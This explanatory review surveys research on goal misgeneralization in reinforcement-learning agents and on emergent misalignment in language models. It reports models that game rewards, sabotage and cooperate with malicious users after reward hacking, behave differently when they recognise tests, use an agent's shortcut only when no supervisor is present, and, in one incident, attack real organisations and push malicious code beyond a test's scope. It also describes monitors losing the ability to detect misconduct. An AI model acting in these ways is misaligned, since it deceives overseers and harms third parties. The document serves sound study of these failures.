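Hubinger and colleagues distinguished the objective a network uses internally from its behavioural objective, the one its behaviour appears to serve. A bottle cap has a behavioural objective of a sort, keeping water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Later experiments mostly concern behavioural objectives, which researchers can study without knowing what happens inside the network.

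Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, applied the idea to robustness in a short note, *2-D Robustness* (2019). Researchers usually treat robustness as one quantity, how much performance falls on new data. Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly capabilities and alignment, to separate capability failures from competent pursuit of the wrong objective. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective might even hinder attempts to shut it down. More robust capabilities can therefore be worse, and people may prefer that a misaligned system become confused in new situations.

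Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to measure either axis. In the comments, one reader suggested inferring a goal from the system's behaviour on new data, then counting how many training steps a second system needs to pursue that goal equally well. Others questioned whether goals and competence can be separated.

### A test for goal-directed behaviour

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formally defined the problem and gave the first experimental demonstrations of it. They had originally called it "objective robustness failure" and took the newer name from Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind.

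Their definition has two conditions. The agent must get a low reward in the new environment, and its behaviour must look like the pursuit of some other goal. To make the second condition precise, they compared two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is a record of what the system did. On one explanation the system is an "agent" that is trying to maximise some reward function R. On the other it is a "device" d, which follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes. The probability of the trajectory under each explanation is

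p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that a system pursuing R would produce the behaviour τ, and η(R) is how plausible R was beforehand. The terms for devices are defined the same way. A system misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average. The most plausible behavioural objectives are then those with the highest p(τ | R) η(R).

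Langosco and colleagues tested the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Each possible goal was to reach a particular square, and the devices chose each move based on the type of square ahead. The researchers generated paths that imitated four kinds of behaviour rather than training a system.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
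| Leads to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 6.7% |
| Leads to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

A lower number in the middle columns means a better explanation. This comparison distinguishes a path to the wrong square from aimless wandering that misses the goal, which reward alone would not do. But the test was easy, because the researchers could list every possible goal and had included the right ones.

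### Agents that learned a substitute goal

The main experiments used modified versions of Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate a new level each time. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen and usually trained on 100,000 levels. The number of levels matters because an agent trained on only a few may memorise sequences of moves, and would then fail on new levels because it had lost the capability to play them.

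In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer. Agents trained without such levels still missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

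This behaviour fits both "run to the right" and "go to the wall at the end", so the researchers made the wall permeable to tell the two goals apart. Their agents had two parts, a critic that predicts future reward and an actor that chooses the moves and learns from the critic's predictions. The critic gave its highest value to positions just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 runs that reached it. On 950 images from the game, the coin's presence made no clear difference to the critic's predictions. The two parts had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin, so giving the critic the right goal might not give the actor the right goal.

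Three other experiments tested different kinds of substitute:

- **A place instead of an object.** An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Other agents trained with the cheese at random positions near the corner. They still relied on location unless that region was quite large.
- **Colour instead of shape.** An agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem.
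- **A means instead of an end.** An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

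Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or give more frequent feedback. One such substitute was collecting keys, which agents did on the way to each reward. The experiments show only that agents can learn such goals, and the researchers left open which ones agents are most likely to learn.

### A broader definition

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues extended the idea to systems that don't learn from rewards. They call a model capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a new prompt or brief further training, would make it do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it achieves that goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model is capable of the intended task in a new setting, but its behaviour there is consistent only with some other goal that also fitted the training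 data.

Unlike the definition by Langosco and colleagues, this one requires that the system could have done what its designers intended. It doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally. It also covers image classifiers that rely on spurious features, such as one that detects snow instead of wolves.

In one of their examples, an agent in a three-dimensional simulated world had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training it often had an expert partner, and it learned to follow the partner's route. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed this partner too and was penalized repeatedly. It received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information needed to notice the mistake.

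This agent did much worse than one moving at random. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and lost little reward. The comparison supports Mikulik's point that an agent that loses its competence can do less harm than one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

Another example involves Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Its prompt contained ten worked examples in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then evaluates an expression. The model also handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user replied. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking at least one question before answering. One could also say the model copied a pattern, so this is weaker evidence of goal-directed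 behaviour than the agent navigating between spheres.

They were unsure whether a third case was goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then applied that goal to harmful ones. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such advice. If they did, the feedback was at fault and the model did not misgeneralize.

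### More varied training

If an agent learns a substitute goal because training never separates it from the intended one, more varied training should help. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere in a level.

Training needs the right kind of variety, and an agent's own success can create a situation that its training lacked. In another of their games, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training in episodes of 100 steps, long enough for the monsters to disappear, fixed the problem.

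Developers can list what never changed in training when the environment is a game, but this is much harder in other settings. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user liked to meet friends in restaurants. The assistant might keep booking restaurants after she has started to prefer video calls. Few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

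### Asking a mentor

A system could instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. Their mentor was a second agent that had trained with coins in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next move.

The researchers first used five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next move to decide when it should ask for help. With each measure, the agent collected more coins than it did without help, even when it asked rarely. But it mostly asked after it had passed the coin and reached the wall at the end of the level. It seldom asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level, which was the change from training.

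They then used a detector of unusual observations, applied either to the image on the screen or to the agent's internal representation of it. Both versions did better than the uncertainty measures, though only slightly when applied to the image. Asking for help at random moments also did much better than the uncertainty measures, and neither version of the detector clearly beat it. Random requests probably worked because many of them came early, while the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

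Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems on the test levels to find out how much better the timing of requests for help could be. A developer could not do this before deployment. Both systems far outperformed the other methods. The system given the screen image asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The system given only the agent's internal representation asked less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often were.

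This suggests that the agent's internal representation contained little or no information about the coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent could do well without representing the coin separately. If so, even an otherwise effective detector that relies on that representation cannot detect that the coin has moved.

### Training where regret is highest

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to find the informative training levels automatically. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the substitute goal perfectly and still do badly on the true one. A maze with cheese in its usual corner is non-distinguishing, because an agent that goes to the corner also reaches the cheese. Most mazes with cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

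Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training mazes and finding it is worth one point. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99 points, so ordinary training puts little pressure on it to change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general result. If the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the substitute is no larger than the permitted shortfall from the best possible training score, then some policy that training could accept will pursue the substitute goal in deployment. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce such a policy.

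Their alternative uses regret, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's actual score:

regret(π, θ) = max over policies π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V(π, θ) is the expected score of policy π on level θ. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains to reduce it. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary can choose only mazes with cheese away from the corner, and the agent's average regret rises from at most 0.01 to as much as 1.

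The guarantee holds because, if the agent can see the whole level, some policy plays every level perfectly and so has zero regret whichever levels the adversary chooses. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on any mix of the available levels, including the mix in deployment. It therefore cannot do badly on the true goal, whatever substitute goals exist.

The researchers tested the idea in three grid games. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first game and on a dish in the second, and the third was a version of keys and chests. Ordinary training required about 10% distinguishing levels in the corner and chest games and about 1% in the dish game, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. In the corner game, every regret-based method they tested worked with 1%, and some needed less.

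The strongest method also edited levels to make new ones and was given the best possible score on each. Agents trained this way learned the intended goal in all three games, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In practice, a developer would have to estimate the best possible score. A common estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved on that level. In the chest game, agents rarely achieved a high score by chance on levels with few chests, so this estimate understated their regret. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

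The approach also requires that developers can create distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on them. For example, the adversary could not choose a pandemic that nobody had thought to simulate.

### How far toy demonstrations go

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), Rose Hadshar called the known examples "sparse, open to interpretation, and not in themselves harmful". Hadshar found only demonstrations, with no case of real-world harm, and some of them involved crude differences between training and test. Moving the cheese out of the corner where it had always been during training shows that the failure is possible, but is weak evidence about less artificial changes. Shah and colleagues concede that they designed many of their examples to fail, so these are poor evidence of how common the problem is.

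One reply is that the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to show the problem clearly. Hadshar considers this plausible, but points out that the evidence would look equally weak if goal misgeneralization never became a serious problem. The agent that followed its partner between spheres is somewhat better evidence, because it came from a separate project and nobody had designed its training to produce this failure. Since 2025, researchers have had much more evidence from language models.

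Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed goal generalisation systematically instead of selecting examples, although still in a toy maze. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, most in two stages with a different object in each. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colours and shapes.

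The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent, given that nothing in the training required them to be. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, similar to a chess rating. For about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. Agents also kept some preference for features of their first goal after training on the second. A simple model of how preferences form, fitted only to agents trained in one stage, predicted the choices of agents trained in two. This is a step towards predicting which goal an agent will learn, but Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals and used only one type of network.

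### Which goal the agent learned

An agent's behaviour is usually consistent with more than one goal. The agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line seemed to prefer colour to shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and attributed the behaviour to the agents learning to detect the goal object through a specific colour channel.

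They first noticed that the original game shrank its images before passing them to the agent. Shrinking made the lines invisible about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time, which may have contributed to the 89% figure. When they redrew the objects to stay visible, most agents still preferred the gem.

The more basic issue was that the agents received colour as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. If it uses green, it has difficulty detecting a red line and goes to the yellow gem. An agent that seems to prefer yellow may therefore be pursuing anything bright in the green grid. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. Others, trained identically except for the random seed, still chose the gem.

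This explanation is incomplete, because an agent's choice between green and red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line. But it shows that "colour instead of shape" was at best a rough description. In Brown and Young's maze, shape usually mattered more than colour, so neither result gives a general rule.

Looking inside the network can provide better evidence. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the agents trained with cheese near the top right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it went to the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances, including how far away the cheese was, predicted its choice 82% of the time. The agent seems to have learned both goals and to pursue one or the other depending partly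 on the layout of the maze.

At one stage of the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of internal values) tracked the position of the cheese. When Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' values with ones from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of mazes. When the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11%. Raising just one of the 32,768 values at that stage often sent the agent towards a place the researchers had picked.

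The control was only partial, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking it. But the experiment partly answers the objection that behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal, because it identifies a component that represents the cheese and affects where the agent goes. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, seemed not to represent the coin internally. An agent that ignores an object may have learned nothing about it, or may represent it and pursue something else, and the two cases may need different remedies.

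### Applying the definition to larger systems

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is hard to use outside small environments. It requires a list of possible goals, an estimate of each goal's plausibility, and the probability of the observed behaviour under each goal. On a grid, the list is the few hundred squares the agent could be trying to reach. Nobody can write such a list for a language model. A different list or different plausibilities might also lead to the same behaviour being classified as a device's rather than an agent's.

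The definition by Shah and colleagues avoids this calculation, but it depends on what counts as a little tuning, and they call their account of capability provisional. Brown and Young's method is easier to apply because it needs only a record of choices. It works best when the possible goals are separate objects that a researcher can offer in pairs.

Hadshar suggests that we may not need a precise account of internal goals. If a sufficiently capable system behaves as though it has the wrong goal, it is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever is happening inside it. This reply works well for an agent that runs past a coin, but less well for a skin cancer classifier that has learned to look for the rulers doctors place beside suspicious lesions. Its behaviour fits two descriptions equally well: it competently detects rulers, or it fails to detect cancer.

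## Harmful behaviour that spreads across domains in language models

In 2025 researchers trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it also began giving malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that a model develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

### From insecure code to malicious advice

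Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from the original GPT-4o.

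A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes rambling answers, which would be a sign of lost capability.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user requested it for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone does not explain the change. The model also differs from a jailbroken one, which complies with requests it should refuse. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests while giving worse answers to open questions.

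Other researchers later produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Harmless examples can also cause it. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They measured misalignment in four ways, including false answers to factual questions and willingness to frame a colleague to gain power. The average misalignment score rose from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

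### How it differs from goal misgeneralization

Like the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, an emergently misaligned model competently pursues the wrong goal. It also seems to keep the ability to behave well. Tagade and colleagues retrained their misaligned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 harmless examples. The average fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 whether the examples were correct medical advice, correct financial advice, general knowledge questions or practice in recognising its own writing. This result meets Shah and colleagues' definition of being capable of good behaviour.

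The stability of either state is less clear. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that a few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once, but the effect depended on superficial differences between the good and bad datasets. After removing those differences, the researchers could push models back and forth between the two states.

Emergent misalignment differs from goal misgeneralization mainly in its training data. The CoinRun agent received correct rewards, but here the training examples are themselves bad, so a model that writes insecure code is doing what it learned to do. The behaviour spreads surprisingly far. The examples are consistent with a model that writes bad code but is otherwise helpful, and also with one that is harmful in general. The training is therefore underspecified, as it is for a classifier that could use either the animal or the background.

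Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks where those tricks earned reward. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and attempt sabotage, although the training had not rewarded any of these. Because the researchers had supplied the tricks, the experiment shows that misconduct can spread this way, but not how often ordinary training would start the process.

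Safety training was also vulnerable to distribution shift. After training on ordinary chat, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable in that setting worked better. This resembles the security class in the insecure-code experiment, since in both cases the model still learns the behaviour but doesn't learn that it betrays the user.

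### The line for harmful behaviour

If harmful behaviour spreads by ordinary generalisation, it may follow the same regularities as accuracy. Models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data tend to fall along a line when both are plotted on probit scales. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of harmful behaviour. They called a consistent pattern of behaviour a persona, and measured the share of a model's answers that showed it in each domain.

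They studied an unsafe persona and a sycophantic one, which agrees with whatever the user believes. For the unsafe persona, they trained models on dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, such as telling a beginner skateboarder to start with stairs and skip the protective gear. They then measured unsafe answers about the other subject and about cooking, cybersecurity, do-it-yourself repairs and social life, which gave ten pairs of training and test domains. For the sycophantic persona, they trained models on either legal or medical advice and tested each on four other subjects.

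The five models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters and came from four families, one of which, Falcon Mamba, does not use the usual transformer design. The researchers varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, and then fitted the line

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. The slope β describes how much the behaviour in the new domain grows as the model learns it in the training domain.

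A single line fitted to all five models had an R² of at least 0.9 for each of the 14 pairs in the main analysis (the ten unsafe pairs and the four sycophantic pairs with legal training). For medical advice and repairs, R² was 0.97.

A more demanding test is to fit the line to four models and use it to predict the fifth. This table also includes the four pairs with sycophantic medical training.

| Predicting a model left out of the fit | Unsafe | Sycophantic |
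|---|---|---|
| Median R² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with negative R² | 7 of 50 | 0 of 40 |
| Median error in the predicted rate | 10.1 points | 9.9 points |

Here an R² of zero means that the line predicts no better than the left-out model's own average, and a negative value means that it predicts worse. The lowest value was −6.81, for OLMo-3 trained on sports and tested on cooking. OLMo-3's unsafe answers about cooking varied little, so even moderate errors were large by comparison.

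The pooled fits make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. The learning rates ranged from one hundred-millionth to one hundredth, so some models had learned almost nothing and others gave unsafe answers nearly every time. A line can explain most of the variation over such a wide range and still be off by ten points for a particular model. A developer also has to fit a new line for each pair of domains, using judged answers from both, so the method can't predict misbehaviour in a domain that nobody has tested.

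### Limiting the spread

Most training choices moved models along the line. On the largest model, changing the weight decay or restricting training to low-rank updates, which limit how many independent changes it can make, altered the slope by at most 0.13. These settings reduced harm elsewhere mainly by making the model learn less of everything in the data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that misalignment usually rose as the loss on the training data fell, and that changing the learning schedule made little difference.

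The slope did change when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers of the network at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within single models. From medical advice to repairs, the slope was 0.37 when they trained the last three layers and 0.63 when they trained the first three.

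A shallower slope can be less safe when a model gives few unsafe medical answers. Suppose both of those lines predict 30% unsafe answers about repairs for a model that gives 50% unsafe medical answers. For a model that gives 95% unsafe medical answers, the shallow line predicts 53% and the steep one 70%. But for a model that gives 10%, the shallow line predicts 16% and the steep one 9%.

The researchers therefore also compared actual models whose unsafe rates in the training domain were within two points of each other. Over 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers lowered the rate in the new domain by a median of 2 points. In the comparisons where both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time in the training domain, the median reduction was 28 points.

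The technique did not work for sycophancy, which spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained. The technique may also limit useful learning. On questions about passages of text, late-layer training again gave shallower slopes, this time between skill on familiar questions and skill on shifted ones. Nobody knows why depth matters. Adding an "unsafe" direction to the model's activations had its strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth.

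The measured rate of bad answers also depends on the scoring threshold. Mukherjee and colleagues counted any potentially dangerous advice as unsafe. When they rescored about 547,000 answers with Betley and colleagues' stricter thresholds, the share of bad answers fell from 25.4% to 4.3%. The linear trends remained, and late-layer training still gave shallower slopes. But much of what spreads in these models is careless advice on other subjects, which is less alarming than answers that express a desire to rule the world.

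### Which questions bring it out

A line predicts the rate for a whole domain, but not which questions will receive harmful answers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that they could estimate this before any harmful training took place. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the planned training prompts, record its internal activations and average them.
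2. Run it on a new question and measure how far that question's activations lie from the average. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.
3. Train the model on the harmful examples.
4. Ask it the question and have another language model score the answer for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

Li and colleagues took 822 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations, choosing ones that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answers averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always fell as distance grew. Before the harmful training, it was −0.07.

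The correlation is between averages over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for individual questions are less precise than it suggests. Li and colleagues also reported the result for the layer that worked best, although many other layers gave similar results. Another possible explanation is that open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer. For the three datasets of bad advice, these questions also tended to lie closer to the training data, so the two effects are hard to separate. This was not the case for insecure code, so distance from the training data is the better explanation there.

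Changing the form of the training data gave more direct evidence. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice and the dataset of unpopular tastes as functions in a program, keeping the content, and rewrote insecure code as conversations about how to write it. On average, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment as the others. The eight standard test questions are conversational, so the code versions presumably resembled them less.

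Li and colleagues argue that these results count against a popular explanation, that the model takes on an evil persona. If it did, they argue, its answers should be harmful on all subjects, not mainly on those near the training data. When they instructed models to be evil, distance had almost no correlation with evilness on average (−0.08). But the correlation was −0.66 for one of the four models and +0.69 for another, so the contrast with training is less clear than the average suggests.

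Tagade and colleagues also doubt that the model adopts a consistent evil character, but for a different reason. They asked models "Who are you?" 100 times after harmful training, and most gave many different answers and often failed to name their developer. On this view, the training damages the model's usual character without replacing it with another.

Harmful behaviour spreads further to questions that resemble the training data, much as CLIP did well on drawings because it had seen many. However, adding a few random characters to the end of a question could greatly change how evil the answer was, and distance from the training data did not predict these changes. A direction fitted to the trained model's earlier answers predicted them better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but it can be fitted only after the harmful training.

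### When the model can recognise a test

All of these rates come from tests, and a developer's tests are a different distribution from real use. A language model may be able to tell the two apart, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

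This is close to the worst case for importance weighting. If nearly every test has some feature that marks it as a test, and real use rarely has that feature, few tests can be reweighted to represent real use. Unlike the systems in earlier examples, a language model may behave differently depending on whether its data comes from training or deployment.

In November 2026 Anthropic published measurements of evaluation awareness in its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Investigators looked for signs inside the model that it was treating a situation as a test and that this was influencing its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports strong signs of this in 43% of test conversations with Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

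A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, but if it does behave differently, the measured rate of misconduct can fall while its behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tempting situations that it takes to be real and in 1% of those it takes to be tests. The developer will measure a misconduct rate of 10.5% if the model recognises half of the tests, and 2.9% if it recognises 90% of them.

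However, a small rise in how often a model recognises tests can't explain a large fall in measured misconduct. Suppose a model recognises 35% of tests and misbehaves in 40%, all of them tests it does not recognise. If recognition rises to 43%, the misconduct rate falls only to about 35%. A much larger fall would need another cause, such as better training, unless the model recognises the kind of test showing the fall more often than others.

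According to cheema, Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in its models' safety, but has published little about how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as low, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The effect of evaluation awareness had also been in question for an earlier model, Mythos 5. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before their release, both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised the tests.

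They investigated the opposite mistake, in which a model takes real people for part of a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network but left its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

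Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found reasons to doubt that this behaviour was a harmless mistake about being in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though less often. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even if the model reasons that nothing is real. This recommendation does not help evaluators interpret good results from a model that recognised the test.

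Developers can also monitor models in use, which avoids any gap between test conditions and real ones. One language model now commonly reviews another's actions and written reasoning, and blocks harmful actions. The reviewer must be able to recognise misconduct from what it sees, which is getting harder, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make misconduct recognisable across AISI's tests of new models, and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

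## Why the field measured lost competence and not wrong goals

When Langosco and colleagues published the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in 2022, they wrote that earlier research had "largely failed to distinguish" it from capability failure. For the previous six years, researchers had measured how far accuracy falls on new data. Both kinds of failure can lower accuracy, but most researchers treated the drop as lost competence.

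The idea of a competent system with the wrong goal predates 2022. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of related concerns back to at least 2016, and one of the posts they cite is by Paul Christiano, who co-wrote that year's safety agenda. Several explanations for the delay are possible, and more than one may be right.

### A correct objective by assumption

The 2016 agenda treated distribution shift as a problem in which the designer chooses the right objective but the system causes harm because its beliefs are false. Amodei and colleagues had less earlier work to draw on for wrong objectives than for shift, and by wrong objectives they meant ones that a designer writes down badly. Neither discussion covered a system that is given a correct objective but learns a different one.

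A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) made a similar division formal. It introduced a set of small grid games, built at DeepMind to test the safety of learning agents. In each game, the agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance function measures how well it does what the designers want. A game poses a robustness problem if the reward and performance functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. The paper classed distribution shift as a robustness problem.

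"AI Safety Gridworlds" tests distribution shift with a game called lava world, in which the agent must cross a lake of lava by a bridge. The agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one point for every step, up to 100 steps. The bridge stays in one place during training, then moves up or down one cell for the test. After a million training steps, two standard learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points in the test. The agents sometimes ran straight at the lava, and sometimes lost 100 points by bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

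These look like capability failures, and the design made any other result unlikely. Leike and colleagues trained the agents on one layout because an agent that had seen many would not need to generalise far. But an agent trained on a single layout tends to memorise a sequence of moves, and it usually fails in a new layout before anyone can see what goal it has.

The classification also affected priorities. Leike and colleagues argued that robustness problems partly correct themselves, because a more robust agent earns more reward, whereas an agent with a faulty reward has no incentive to fix it. They took this to suggest that safety researchers should give specification problems higher priority. The delivery robot that stacks its parcels beside the lift doesn't fit this argument. Its failure counts as a robustness problem because its reward was correct, but it already earned full reward in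 the training building, so it had no incentive to change.

Another game comes closer to the problem of wrong goals under distribution shift. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes and takes away 30 points if the agent uses a shortcut. Both algorithms learned to use the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. Leike and colleagues worried about agents that behave well in tests and differently in deployment, but they classed the game as a specification problem because the visible reward did not always penalise the shortcut.

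This framing may explain what safety researchers chose to study, but it explains mainstream research less well, since the main benchmark papers on shift mostly did not cite the 2016 agenda. A better framing was also available by 2018, when DeepMind researchers distinguished the objective designers have in mind, the one they write down, and the one the system's behaviour reveals. Shah and colleagues later used this scheme to define goal misgeneralization as a gap between the written and revealed objectives. The first experiments on it came four years after the scheme was published.

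### One number for two failures

Another explanation is that researchers study what they can measure. *2-D Robustness*, the 2019 note that separated capabilities from alignment, observed that people usually treat robustness as one quantity because they have clear metrics for it. They can compare performance on familiar and new data, but a wrong answer lowers the score equally whether the system lost competence or pursued the wrong goal.

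In CoinRun, however, Langosco and colleagues separated the two failures using only simple counts of how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end of the level without the coin. But researchers must guess the substitute goal before they know what to count.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't require such a guess. It splits a model's error into two parts:

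error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model answers 14 every time, and another answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time. Both have an average squared error of 16. The first model's error is all bias, because its answers never vary. The second model's error is all variance, because its answers average 10. *The Hot Mess of AI* associates bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, and variance with failures that resemble industrial accidents.

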